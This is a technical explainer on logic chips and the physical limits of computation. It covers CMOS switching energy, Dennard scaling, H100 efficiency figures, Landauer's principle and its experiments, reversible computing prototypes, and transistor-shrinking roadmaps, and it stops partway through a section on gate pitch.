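# Logic chips and the physical limits of computation

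## How a logic chip works and how its progress is measured

A logic chip is a piece of silicon that performs calculations, whereas a memory chip stores data. Logic chips include the processors in phones and laptops, as well as AI accelerators, which companies use to train and run AI models (such as NVIDIA's graphics processors, or GPUs, and Google's TPUs). A logic chip calculates using transistors, which are microscopic electrical switches. For sixty years, chipmakers have improved logic chips mainly by shrinking the transistors. Between 1971, when Intel released the 4004 microprocessor, and 2020, the linear dimensions of a transistor shrank by a factor of about 1,000 and the number of transistors on a single chip rose about 15-million-fold, according to the journalist Samuel K. Moore in *The Node Is Nonsense* (2020).

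Some chip features are now a few atoms across, so they cannot keep shrinking indefinitely. How much room for improvement remains depends on the limit considered. Today's chips all dissipate orders of magnitude more heat than the Landauer limit, the least that thermodynamics allows for erasing a bit, but they are much closer to the limits on chips of broadly the current design. Comparing chips with these limits requires units, which are hard to understand without knowing what happens inside a chip when it calculates.

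### Switches and gates

Current in a transistor flows through a short strip of silicon, the channel, between two terminals, the source and the drain. Over the channel, behind a thin insulating layer, sits a third terminal, the gate. A voltage on the gate draws charge carriers into the channel, and once that voltage passes a certain level, the threshold voltage, the channel conducts. The output of one transistor can set the gate voltage of the next, so switches can control other switches. (In the newest chips the gate wraps around thin stacked sheets of silicon, the nanosheet transistor, but the principle is the same.)

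CMOS, the standard way of building logic since the 1980s, uses transistors in complementary pairs. An n-type transistor conducts when its gate voltage is high, and a p-type transistor conducts when it is low. High voltage stands for 1 and low voltage for 0. In the simplest circuit, the inverter, a p-type transistor links the output to the power supply, an n-type transistor links the output to ground, and both take the same input. An input of 1 completes the path to ground and cuts the path to the supply, so the output drops to 0. An input of 0 does the reverse, so the output rises to 1.

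Four transistors arranged in the same way make a NAND gate, whose output is 0 only when both inputs are 1. (Engineers use "gate" both for small circuits like this one and for the transistor terminal.) A circuit made only of NAND gates can compute any logical or arithmetic function if it has enough of them. A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit whole numbers needs about 368 transistors, according to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023).

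CMOS's paired transistors keep chips cool. When a CMOS circuit is settled, an "off" transistor always separates the supply from ground, so hardly any current flows, and the circuit draws appreciable power only while it changes state. The nMOS logic of the 1970s lacked this arrangement, and the last big nMOS chips dissipated over 10 watts. A comparable CMOS processor used roughly a tenth of the power, according to *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005).

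### What one switching event costs

The output of a logic gate connects to wires and to the gates of other transistors, which together behave as a capacitor, a store of charge. To switch the output to 1, the circuit has to charge that capacitance C to the supply voltage V. The supply delivers a charge of CV at voltage V, so it provides energy CV². Half of that, ½CV², is stored on the capacitor, and the other half turns to heat in the p-type transistor. When the output next goes to 0, the n-type transistor drains the capacitor to ground, and the stored half becomes heat as well. One full cycle therefore turns CV² into heat. Some papers use ½CV², which is the figure for a single transition. The resistance of the transistors affects how long charging takes but, in ordinary abrupt switching, not how much heat is produced.

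Wires on a chip have a capacitance of about 2 picofarads per centimetre, which Ho and colleagues describe as nearly independent of how small the wires are. Charging and discharging one millimetre of wire at 1 volt therefore takes about 0.2 picojoules (a picojoule is 10⁻¹² joules). They estimate that a whole arithmetic operation on 16-bit numbers takes roughly 0.15 picojoules. Sending one bit a millimetre across a chip can therefore take about as much energy as the calculation that uses it, and moving data over distance accounts for a large part of any chip's energy use.

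The energy of each switching event is proportional to the square of the supply voltage, so halving the voltage cuts that energy to a quarter. This makes a lower supply voltage the most valuable improvement a new generation of transistors can bring.

### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

Popular accounts often treat Moore's law and Dennard scaling as the same trend. Moore's law concerns how many components it is economical to put on a chip, and Dennard scaling concerns how much power smaller components use.

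Gordon Moore, then at Fairchild Semiconductor, wrote about cost in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965). Putting more components on a chip divides the cost of the silicon and its package among more of them, but bigger circuits are more likely to fail in manufacturing, so at any given time some number of components gives the lowest cost per component. This number, which Moore called the "complexity for minimum component costs", was about 50 in 1965. He observed that it had roughly doubled every year and projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975.

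Ten years later, in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), Moore broke down the roughly 65,000-fold growth in components per chip since 1959 by cause. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20, finer lines for about 32, and cleverer circuits and devices for the remaining factor of 100. He expected at most another factor of four from cleverer circuits and devices, so he lowered his forecast to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade, which is the rate people now mean by Moore's law.

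Most people also leave out the part of Moore's law about cost. The magazine Asterisk, using figures from the consultancy International Business Strategies, reported in 2023 that the cost per transistor had stopped falling in 2011, while the number of transistors per chip kept growing. The law as Moore worded it in 1965 arguably ended in 2011.

Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET’s with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (1974) how to shrink a transistor by any factor κ. Their method divides every dimension and voltage by κ and multiplies the doping (the concentration of added atoms that sets the silicon's electrical behaviour) by κ. The electric field inside the device (voltage over distance) then stays the same, so the small transistor behaves like a scaled copy of the large one. Current, capacitance and circuit delay each fall by a factor of κ. Power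 per circuit and area both fall by a factor of κ², so power per unit area does not change.

The group tested this with κ = 5 by comparing a device with a channel about 5 micrometres long to one with a channel about 1 micrometre long. The current-voltage curves of the two devices matched closely after both axes were rescaled fivefold, although the group thought the current matched so exactly partly by luck.

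To see the effect on heat, suppose one square millimetre holds a million logic gates and a tenth of them go through a full cycle at each clock tick. The middle column applies Dennard's recipe with κ = 2. The last column halves every dimension again but leaves the voltage unchanged.

| | Starting point | Dimensions and voltage halved | Dimensions halved again, voltage fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates per mm² | 1 million | 4 million | 16 million |
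| Capacitance per gate | 10 fF | 5 fF | 2.5 fF |
| Supply voltage | 2 V | 1 V | 1 V |
| Energy per cycle, CV² | 40 fJ | 5 fJ | 2.5 fJ |
| Clock frequency | 100 MHz | 200 MHz | 400 MHz |
| Power per mm² | 0.4 W | 0.4 W | 1.6 W |

With the full recipe, the chip has four times the gates at twice the speed and runs no hotter. With the voltage fixed, power per area quadruples. Even if the clock stayed at 200 MHz, the chip's power would still double to 0.8 watts. The energy row matters most for what follows. Halving the dimensions used to cut the energy of a switching event to an eighth, but without a lower voltage it only cuts it in half.

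The voltage stopped falling because of leakage. A transistor below its threshold voltage still passes a little current. That current depends exponentially on the gate voltage, with a steepness that depends on temperature and does not improve as transistors shrink. Dennard's group had already noted in 1974 that this steepness was the one device characteristic that did not scale. Chipmakers who lower the supply voltage must also lower the threshold to keep transistors fast, but a lower threshold lets more current through when the transistors are off. According to Dennard, Cai and Kumar's figures in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (2006), lowering the threshold of a hot chip by 100 millivolts multiplies its leakage about tenfold. They judged that high-performance chips had reached the optimum at the 90 nm generation, with a supply of 1 to 1.2 volts,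 because lowering the supply and threshold voltages further would have raised total power for the same performance. They projected that power density would rise fourfold over the next two generations if voltage stayed constant and clock speeds kept rising, as shown in the last column of the table.

Chipmakers had never followed Dennard's scaling rules exactly. Horowitz and colleagues show that supply voltage stayed at 5 volts until the mid-1990s, fell roughly in step with feature size down to the 130 nm generation, and then barely changed. Meanwhile, designers raised clock frequency faster than the transistors alone would have allowed, and power density rose about thirtyfold. By the mid-2000s there was no room for further increases. Clock speeds have been flat since 2004, according to Asterisk.

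The claim in the title of Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) seems right for the decades up to 2005, since chips would otherwise have overheated. But transistor counts have kept rising without it in the twenty years since, although designers had to stop chasing speed and turn to parallelism. Two units at half speed do the work of one at full speed and use less energy, because slower circuits can run at a lower voltage. An AI accelerator, with thousands of arithmetic units side by side, is about the most extreme example of this approach.

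### Density, and why node names are not lengths

Transistor density, the number of transistors per square millimetre, is the most direct measure of how much transistors have shrunk. The industry usually refers instead to nodes, which are generations of manufacturing technology with names such as "5 nm", "2 nm" or "A14". Until the mid-1990s, the number in a node's name matched both the length of the transistor's gate and half the spacing between neighbouring metal wires. Each generation shrank both by about 30 percent, which roughly halved the area of a transistor (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5).

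Node names then stopped matching gate lengths. Transistors of the 130 nm node had 70 nm gates, and those of Intel's 22 nm node had 26 nm gates. Intel's Mark Bohr admitted in IEEE Spectrum's *The Status of Moore's Law* that he could not point to any 32 nm dimension in the company's 32 nm node. The names kept shrinking by habit, and EDACafe (2020) quotes the industry's roadmap authors as saying that each new one simply became 70 percent of the last. "2 nm" can mean three different sets of dimensions at TSMC, Intel and Samsung, according to All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap*.

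Engineers who want a real length use two, the smallest distance from one gate to the next and the smallest distance from one wire to the next. For the 5 nm node, the industry roadmap gave 48 nm and 36 nm. Their product, 1,728 square nanometres, approximates the smallest area a transistor can occupy, or about 580 million transistors per square millimetre. No real chip reaches this density. The densest memory array that Samuel K. Moore found on TSMC's 5 nm process reached the equivalent of 286 million, and ordinary logic packs less tightly than memory because its wiring is irregular. A density figure therefore means little unless the reader knows whether it describes a memory array, a standard mix of logic gates or the average over a whole chip.

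### Speed, energy, price, and the H100 as a yardstick

For AI the useful output of a chip is arithmetic. A FLOP is one operation, an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in floating-point form, which is the binary version of scientific notation: some bits hold the digits, some the exponent and one the sign. Speed is then FLOP per second. Energy efficiency is FLOP per joule, which equals FLOP per second per watt. Price-performance is the FLOP per second that one dollar of hardware buys. (Multiplied by the seconds a chip will work in its lifetime, it gives FLOP per dollar, leaving out electricity.)

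NVIDIA's H100, an AI accelerator from 2022, has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres of silicon, an average of about 98 million per square millimetre (NVIDIA, 2022). It draws up to 700 watts and performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers (FP16). Dividing speed by power gives about 1.4 × 10¹² FP16 operations per joule, or 0.7 picojoules per operation. The arithmetic itself uses about 0.15 picojoules, which suggests that about four-fifths of the energy goes to everything else, such as moving data, control and leakage.

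The number format has to go with every such figure. Fewer bits mean less precision, less data to move and much smaller circuits. By the rough rule that Ho and colleagues use, the transistors in a multiplier grow with the square of the number of bits, from about 300 at 4 bits to about 4,800 at 16. Neural networks tolerate low precision well, and AI developers have moved steadily towards it, as Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of over 180 accelerators, has documented. The same H100, at the same 700 watts, gives very different results by format:

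| Format | Operations per second | Operations per joule |
|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 0.067 × 10¹⁵ | 0.1 × 10¹² |
| FP32 | 0.067 × 10¹⁵ | 0.1 × 10¹² |
| FP16 | 0.99 × 10¹⁵ | 1.4 × 10¹² |
| FP8 | 1.98 × 10¹⁵ | 2.8 × 10¹² |

The large jump between FP32 and FP16 comes more from dedicated matrix-multiplication circuits, which do not handle full FP32, than from the format itself. Price-performance changes in the same proportion as performance, since the chip's price is the same in every row. Transistor density does not depend on the format, though lower precision lets designers fit more arithmetic units into the same number of transistors.

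Manufacturers' headline numbers can rest on different assumptions and number formats. NVIDIA's specification sheet lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion FP16 operations per second, twice the figure above, because that number assumes sparsity, a feature that skips part of the work when many of the numbers are zero. Halving it gives the dense rate, which applies to ordinary matrix multiplication. NVIDIA also advertised the H100 as about six times faster than its predecessor, the A100, but a factor of two came from comparing FP8 on the H100 with FP16 on the A100.

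The H100 is a fixed point of comparison, but it is no longer the best chip. NVIDIA's later B200 has 208 billion transistors, according to Wccftech, and is made on a process with the same 4 nm label, so much of its gain comes from using more silicon and little from packing transistors more densely. In April 2026 benchmarks that NVIDIA cites, the B200 ran one open-weight language model for about $0.02 per million tokens (the word fragments that such models process), compared with $0.09 on the H100, but the two chips ran different software.

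AI developers care about chip progress because a model's quality improves fairly predictably with compute, the total number of operations used to train it. According to Asterisk's summary of a relation OpenAI found in 2020, ten times the compute lowers a language model's prediction error by about 11 percent. Compute is the product of training time, number of chips, peak speed per chip and utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that a real training run achieves (30 to 75 percent, also according to Asterisk). Developers can buy more chips, but each one needs electricity. A training run of 10²⁶ FP16 operations on H100s would use about 20 gigawatt-hours even if every chip ran at its peak rate, and a chip with twice the FLOP per joule would use about 10 gigawatt-hours.

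## The least energy and time that physics allows for a computation

Thermodynamics limits how many operations a machine can perform per joule, at least if it erases information as it calculates. Other laws of physics limit how quickly matter can compute and how quickly signals can cross a machine. These limits apply to any computer, with or without transistors, but they differ greatly in importance. The most famous ones are loose, which means they are so far from what real machines achieve that engineers always run into some other obstacle first. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) distinguishes loose limits from tight ones, which real machines come close to.

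### Landauer's principle

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information always produces heat. Take a memory that holds one bit and is equally likely to hold 0 or 1. Its entropy, which measures how many states it could be in, is k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and the 2 counts the states. A reset forces the memory into 0 whatever it held before. Only one state remains, and ln 1 is zero, so the memory has lost entropy of k ln 2. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total entropy to fall on average, so the surroundings must gain at least that much. Surroundings at temperature T gain it by absorbing heat of at least

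Q = kT ln 2

This is the Landauer limit. At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, it is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Some papers give 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is kT without the factor ln 2.

Resetting a bit dissipates energy because two possible earlier states end up as the same state. If the memory is known to hold 1, a machine can in principle change it to 0 without dissipating energy, but a reset that must work without that knowledge has to dissipate some. Most logic gates also turn several possible earlier states into one. A NAND gate whose output is 1 could have had any of three pairs of inputs, and Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, count AND, NAND, OR and XOR all as irreversible for this reason. An ordinary chip therefore erases information at nearly every step.

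Neither cooling a chip nor tolerating errors does much to get round the limit. A chip in liquid helium at 4 kelvin has a limit 75 times lower than at room temperature, but even a perfect refrigerator would cancel the gain through the work it uses to pump the heat back up to room temperature. Frank (2021) notes in *Reversible Computing* that the T that matters is the temperature of the place where the heat ends up. Gammaitoni (2018) calculates in *Beating the Landauer's limit by trading energy with uncertainty* that a reset that fails with probability p needs only kT [ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)], because it leaves some of the uncertainty in place. With 20 percent errors, that is about a quarter of the usual minimum. With 1 percent errors, which is still far too many for a computer, the saving is only 8 percent.

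### How experimenters tested it

Nobody tested the principle directly for fifty years because the heat is so small. Researchers eventually tracked a particle's motion and calculated the heat from that. Bérut and his colleagues in Lyon, who published their first results in 2012, used a laser to hold a silica bead two micrometres wide in water. The laser jumped between two points 10,000 times a second, which gave the bead two resting places about a micrometre apart, one for 0 and one for 1. To erase the bit, they dimmed the laser until the energy barrier between the two places fell from more than 8 kT to 2.2 kT. Then they moved the water past the bead to push it towards 0, and raised the barrier again.

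Slower erasure produced less heat, and the excess over the limit shrank in inverse proportion to the duration. Extrapolating to infinitely slow erasure gave 0.72 kT, against a predicted 0.693 kT, with an uncertainty of about 0.15 kT on each measurement. But the bead sometimes ended up in the wrong place, and the group averaged only over the successful runs.

Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014) removed this weakness in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*. They steered a 200-nanometre particle with electric fields and used a barrier of 13 kT, high enough to make accidental hops very rare. They measured 0.71 ± 0.03 kT for erasure. In a control, they lowered and raised the barrier in the same way but did not push the particle to either side. The particle could end up in either place, so the procedure erased nothing, and the energy it used extrapolated to 0.05 ± 0.03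 kT. This control is probably the best evidence that the heat comes from the erasure and not from lowering and raising the barrier.

Later work made the tests faster and more precise. Dago, Pereda and colleagues (2021), in *Information and thermodynamics*, used a tiny vibrating lever as the memory and measured the limit as 0.695 ± 0.012 kT. A complete erasure in about 100 milliseconds took only 10 percent more energy than the limit, whereas earlier experiments had needed about 30 seconds to get close. *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (2014) reports that erasing magnetic bits also released heat within two standard deviations of the limit.

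The limit applies to the average over many runs. In a single run, random thermal motion sometimes does part of the work, and the heat released can fall below kT ln 2 or even be negative. The figures also exclude the energy used by the equipment. The laser in Lyon delivered at least 15 milliwatts, or 0.6 joules over a 40-second erasure, which is about 10²⁰ times the heat being measured. The tests therefore confirm the principle but do not bring an efficient computer any closer. Most physicists accept the principle, but some philosophers of physics, such as John Norton, still object that the usual derivations are circular.

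Every group reached the limit only by erasing slowly. Slow erasure takes an average energy of kT ln 2 + B/τ, where τ is the duration and B depends on the device. B was about 8 kT-seconds for the bead and about 0.004 kT-seconds for a lever like Dago's, so better hardware can greatly reduce the extra energy needed to erase quickly.

Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026), in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, took the lever experiments further, using erasure procedures that a neural network had learned in simulation. When they erased the bit in less than the roughly two milliseconds the lever needs to pass heat to the surrounding air, the lever heated up. The minimum energy for such fast erasure is kT instead of kT ln 2, plus an overhead that still grows with speed. The learned procedures came close to this minimum, but the group does not claim they are the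 best possible. The change from kT ln 2 to kT is an increase of only 44 percent, which barely affects how far chips are from the limit.

### From erased bits to operations per joule

At the Landauer limit, one joule is enough to erase about 3 × 10²⁰ bits. Converting this to FLOP per joule requires an assumption about how many bits an arithmetic operation erases. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, which they describe as a rough research note, assume about 10 for 8-bit numbers. An operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and returns one, which erases 8 bits, and they add a little for intermediate steps. This gives a limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. They estimate that current chips achieve about 10¹³, which leaves 6.5 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of room for improvement. The H100 achieves 2.8 × 10¹² in FP8,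 about 7 orders of magnitude below the limit.

Ten erasures is a very optimistic figure for a circuit of ordinary gates. It would be right for a circuit that loses nothing internally and discards only the leftover bits at the end. By the rough rule of Ho and colleagues, an 8-bit multiplier needs about 1,200 transistors, or some 300 gates of four transistors each. Every gate overwrites its old output when new inputs arrive. If each overwriting erases about one bit, one multiplication erases about 300 bits, thirty times the assumed number. (The true minimum for such a circuit would be somewhat lower, because the outputs of neighbouring gates are correlated.)

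Ten can also be too high. When a chip multiplies matrices, it uses the same inputs many times and keeps them in memory throughout, so physics does not require it to erase 8 bits for each operation. A machine that erased nothing would have no Landauer limit. Landauer's principle therefore sets a minimum energy per erased bit, and any figure in FLOP per joule also depends on the choice of circuit.

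The calculation also assumes that each erasure uses only the minimum energy, which is unrealistic for a memory that has to be reliable. A bit keeps its value because an energy barrier separates 0 from 1, and the chance that thermal motion carries it over a barrier of height E is roughly proportional to e^(−E/kT). In the Lyon experiment, a barrier of 8 kT kept the bead in place for about 3,000 seconds on average, which was long enough for a run lasting under a minute. A chip needs a much higher barrier because it has many more chances to fail. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at about 1.83 billion clock cycles per second, which gives about 1.5 × 10²⁰ opportunities for a thermal fault every second. If each opportunity leads to a fault with probability e^(−E/kT), the barrier has to be about 46 kT to keep faults down to one per second, and about 66 kT for one in ten years. Frank's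 figure for the smallest practical transistor gate is similar, about 40 kT. These barriers, from 8 to 66 kT, are about 12 to 95 times the minimum of kT ln 2.

A high barrier does not have to waste energy. Jun's group used 13 kT and dissipated only 0.71 kT, because they raised and lowered the barrier slowly and got most of the energy back. An ordinary logic gate gets nothing back, since it turns the whole of its stored energy into heat in every cycle. If each erased bit costs 40 kT, the estimates change as follows:

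| Energy per erased bit | Bits erased per 8-bit operation | Operations per joule | Orders of magnitude above 10¹³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| kT ln 2 | 10 | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 6.5 |
| kT ln 2 | 300 | 1 × 10¹⁸ | 5.1 |
| 40 kT | 10 | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 4.8 |
| 40 kT | 300 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 3.3 |

The last row is the most relevant to a machine that uses ordinary gates and throws its signal energy away. It leaves room for improvement by a factor of about two thousand, rather than three million. Real circuits have even less room, because their gates use wider transistors than the minimum, drive several other gates and have wires to charge. Frank estimates that these overheads multiply the energy by roughly 500, to about 20,000 kT per bit. This is one reason why today's chips are much closer to the CMOS efficiency limit than to Landauer's.

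### How fast matter can compute

Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin used quantum mechanics to show in 1998 that a system with average energy E above its lowest possible energy needs a time of at least h/4E, where h is Planck's constant, to change into a state that a measurement can reliably distinguish from the original. Computing requires changes of this kind, so a machine with more energy can take more steps per second.

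Hans-Joachim Bremermann had proposed a similar bound in the 1960s. He counted the whole mass of a computer as energy, E = mc², and divided by h, which limits one kilogram of matter to c²/h, or about 1.36 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd applied the Margolus-Levitin bound to an imaginary "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. Its limit is 4mc²/h, about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, four times Bremermann's figure. To reach that speed, the laptop would have to convert all of its mass into energy, becoming a ball of radiation at hundreds of millions of degrees.

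These bounds do not constrain any real chip. The silicon of an H100 weighs a gram or two, for which Bremermann's formula allows about 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second. If every transistor on the chip switched in every clock cycle, the total would be 1.5 × 10²⁰ switching events per second, 27 orders of magnitude lower. A chip cannot use the energy in its own mass, so a fairer comparison starts from the energy that goes into a single bit. Even if that were only kT ln 2, the Margolus-Levitin bound would allow a change every 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ seconds, more than 9,000 times as fast as the H100's clock. Real switches use much more energy, so their speed limit is higher still.

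Markov reports that such bounds would let Moore's law continue for another 150 to 600 years, and he dismisses them as too loose to limit practical computers. They may not be strict either, since later theoretical work found that quantum computers could in principle use arbitrarily little energy per step if they chain their operations together cleverly.

### The distance a signal can travel

The speed of light is a much tighter constraint. One clock cycle of the H100 lasts about 0.55 nanoseconds, and light travels about 16 centimetres in that time. The chip is nearly 3 centimetres across, so light could cross it five or six times per cycle. Markov points out that at 5 gigahertz the distance would be 6 centimetres, already close to the size of a chip. Light takes about 600 clock cycles to cross a data hall 100 metres long, so accelerators at opposite ends cannot work in step.

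Signals on a chip's thin wires travel far slower than light because each signal has to charge the wire through the wire's resistance. Markov writes that a signal can no longer cross a chip in one clock cycle, and that wires have caused more delay than gates since about 2000. Designers break up long wires with repeaters, which are gates that only refresh the signal. In 2014, repeaters made up 50 to 80 percent of all gates in high-performance chips.

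Finite signal speed also limits how much parallelism can help. Markov singles out a 1988 result by Fisher on this as one of the few reasonably tight limits. Suppose a flat chip has unlimited computing units, each of which performs one step per tick and sends signals at a fixed speed. After t ticks, only units within a distance proportional to t can have influenced the answer. There are about t² such units, each of which has performed at most t steps, so at most about t³ steps can have contributed. A calculation of T steps therefore takes at least about the cube root of T ticks. In a three-dimensional block of units, the same reasoning gives the fourth root. For a trillion steps, these minimums are on the order of 10,000 ticks on a flat chip and 1,000 in a block.

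Engineers could move towards the better figure by stacking logic in layers, but two or three layers do not change how the time grows. Changing that would take an ever-increasing number of layers. The bound limits how soon a single answer can arrive, but a machine can still work on many separate answers at once. Markov exempts web search and multimedia processing from the problem. He concludes that designers should keep units that exchange data close together, which also saves energy.

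Markov considers energy the most critical limit in computer design, even though Landauer's bound is loose, because heat stops chips from going faster. He thinks the large gap between present technology and the energy limits suggests that there is more to gain from improving energy use than from improving the use of space and time.

### Reversible computing

Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy only for erasing information, so a computer that never erased anything would not be subject to that limit. Landauer considered such a machine but gave up on the idea because it would have to record every step and would soon run out of memory. His IBM colleague Charles Bennett found a solution in 1973, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025).

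Adding 2 and 2 to get 4 loses information, because 1 and 3 give the same sum. A circuit that returns the sum together with one of the inputs loses nothing, since subtraction recovers the other input. Every logic gate can be made to work like this. The Toffoli gate, for example, takes three bits and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, and a second pass through the gate restores all three bits to their original values. A long calculation with such gates leaves behind many intermediate results. To clear them without erasing anything, Bennett's machine does the calculation, copies the answer into blank memory and then runs the calculation backwards, which returns every intermediate bit to its starting value. Only the input and the answer remain.

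Running everything backwards takes twice as long. In 1989 Bennett showed how to save much of that time by using somewhat more memory.

Reversible logic on its own would save almost nothing in today's chips, because a CMOS gate loses its energy by charging and discharging abruptly, whatever function it computes. Markov notes that moving a bit along a wire is logically reversible, yet wires and their repeaters use 30 to 60 percent of a conventional chip's energy. To save energy, reversible circuits must therefore also charge slowly, which engineers call adiabatic switching.

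An abrupt transition turns ½CV² into heat. If the supply voltage rises gradually over a time t, a nearly constant current of CV/t flows through the resistance R of the transistor and the wire. The heat is the current squared times R times t, or (RC/t) × CV². When t is 10 times RC, this is a fifth of the heat from an abrupt transition, and when t is 100 times RC, it is a fiftieth. If the voltage then falls just as gradually, the energy stored on the capacitor can flow back into the supply. To recover this energy, the supply has to be a resonator, a circuit in which energy swings back and forth as in a pendulum.

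To remove the charge gradually, the circuit must be able to determine whether a given point is at 1 or 0, because connecting that point to a supply at the wrong voltage causes a sudden rush of current and loses the energy. An ordinary gate no longer has this information once its inputs have changed, but a reversible circuit can always recompute it from the data it has kept.

The most obvious drawback of reversible computing is speed, since heat per operation falls only in proportion to the circuit's speed. In 2022 Hannah Earley, then at Cambridge, worked out this relationship precisely and found that even a reversible computer must give off some heat. Slowness is tolerable for work that many chips can share, including most AI computation. Ten times as many chips, each running at a tenth of the speed, do the same work with about a tenth of the energy. But four years of electricity for a 700-watt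 H100 costs about $2,500 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a small fraction of the chip's price, so buying ten times as many chips to save energy would be a bad deal for most buyers at present. Frank's economic argument for reversible computing depends on devices becoming much cheaper to make. Buying the extra chips looks better for a company that cannot get more electricity at any price.

Reversible circuits also take up more space because they need resonators and more transistors. In a design from Frank's group at Sandia National Laboratories, an AND gate needs 14 transistors and an OR gate 16, compared with 4 for an ordinary NAND gate. Each signal in that design goes through a cycle of at least eight ticks.

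Errors bring back a little of the Landauer heat, because correcting a fault means erasing the record of what went wrong. If one gate operation in a million fails, the correction has to erase at least 2 × 10⁻⁵ bits per operation, which releases negligible heat. Keeping faults that rare is harder, because it requires strong signals and therefore a lot of circulating energy. A circuit that uses 20,000 kT per bit, Frank's estimate for realistic logic, would have to recover more than 99.99 percent of that energy in each cycle to dissipate less than kT ln 2 per bit. Frank also notes that bringing signals back into step after their timing has drifted always dissipates energy.

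### Prototypes in 2025 and 2026

Engineers at MIT, including Frank, built reversible processor chips in the 1990s, but industry showed little interest. In 2020 his group at Sandia simulated a simple reversible circuit on an old 180 nm process, running at 1 megahertz. The circuit lost about 7 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules per transistor per cycle. Frank considers this substantially better than ordinary CMOS will ever achieve, but the loss is about 2,400 times the Landauer limit, and the circuit ran at less than a thousandth of the H100's clock speed. Researchers at Yokohama National University have built superconducting reversible circuits. In simulations at around 10 megahertz, these circuits have losses below kT ln 2 even at 4 kelvin, but refrigeration multiplies the energy use by roughly a thousand.

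Vaire Computing, a London start-up that Earley co-founded and where Frank now works, is the furthest along commercially. In May 2025 the company told Fortune that initial tests showed its technique could halve the electricity used for many computations, but nobody had independently verified the result (Kahn 2025). In August its test chip, Ice River, used about 30 percent less energy than a regular chip doing the same calculation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Frank describes Ice River as the first chip to combine reversible logic with a resonant power supply on the chip itself.

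Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives more detailed figures, with energy-recovery factors of 1.77 for an array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder, at a data rate of 500 megahertz. If the factor is the energy of a conventional circuit divided by that of Vaire's, the adder saves 29 percent, which fits the other report, and the array saves 44 percent, which is close to the "half" of May. The adder is the better guide to computing because an array of capacitors does not calculate anything.

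A saving of 30 percent closes about 0.15 of the 6.5 orders of magnitude between current chips and Davidson and colleagues' limit. The chip was a demonstration, and Earley told eeNews Europe that the team had put most of its effort into the resonator and kept the logic simple and unoptimised. He said a second chip would aim for competitive power, performance and area. Outside engineers who spoke to Science News were encouraging about the result but cautious about the timetable. Aatmesh Shrivastava of Northeastern University expects the technology to take a long time to become mainstream, because it is slow and using more chips to compensate raises the cost.

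FirstPrinciples reports that Vaire plans a commercially competitive chip for 2027 or 2028. FirstPrinciples also cites theoretical estimates that reversible chips could be up to 4,000 times as efficient as ordinary ones, but no measurement yet supports a gain near that size. In November 2026, Vaire's website listed a year of press coverage but no second chip and no product.

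## What stops a silicon transistor from shrinking

Reversible chips are still prototypes, and the industry's main plan is to keep improving ordinary CMOS. The limit that matters for that plan is how small a silicon transistor can be and still work as a switch. Some layers in a current transistor are about 5 nanometres thick, and neighbouring atoms in a silicon crystal are about a quarter of a nanometre apart. Other parts of the transistor are ten times larger, and the node name does not indicate which parts are near the limit.

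### Node name, gate length and gate pitch

The "2 nm" transistor that IBM presented in 2021 has a gate length of 12 nm, roughly the distance current travels under the gate from source to drain. Its gate pitch is 44 nm and its silicon sheets are 40 nm wide and 5 nm thick, according to Tom's Hardware's *IBM Unveils World's First 2nm Chip with Nanosheet Tech*, so even the smallest of these dimensions is more than twice the 2 nm in the name.

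The gate pitch, the distance from one gate to the next, must include the gate, a metal contact and two insulating spacers that separate the contact from the gates on either side (SemiWiki, *Standard Cell Scaling*). Shortening the gate therefore shrinks only part of the pitch.

Gate pitch has almost stopped falling. Industry roadmaps have listed 48 nm for the 5 nm, 3 nm and 2 nm nodes in turn. Ho and colleagues report that the 2022 edition of the main roadmap forecasts 38 nm by 2037. Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* describes a similar forecast that the Belgian research centre imec published in 2026. In the table below, cell height is the height of the standard blocks from which designers assemble logic, and the last column is cell height times gate pitch, which approximates the area that logic needs.

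| Node name | Expected | Gate pitch | Cell height | Pitch × height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 ("2 nm") | now | 48 nm | 132 nm | 6,336 nm² |
| A14 ("1.4 nm") | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 5,175 nm² |
| A10 ("1 nm") | 2030–31 | 42 nm | 98 nm | 4,116 nm² |
| A7 ("0.7 nm") | 2033 | 42 nm | 80 nm | 3,360 nm² |
| A5 ("0.5 nm") | 2035–36 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 2,688 nm² |
| A3 ("0.3 nm") | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 1,950 nm² |

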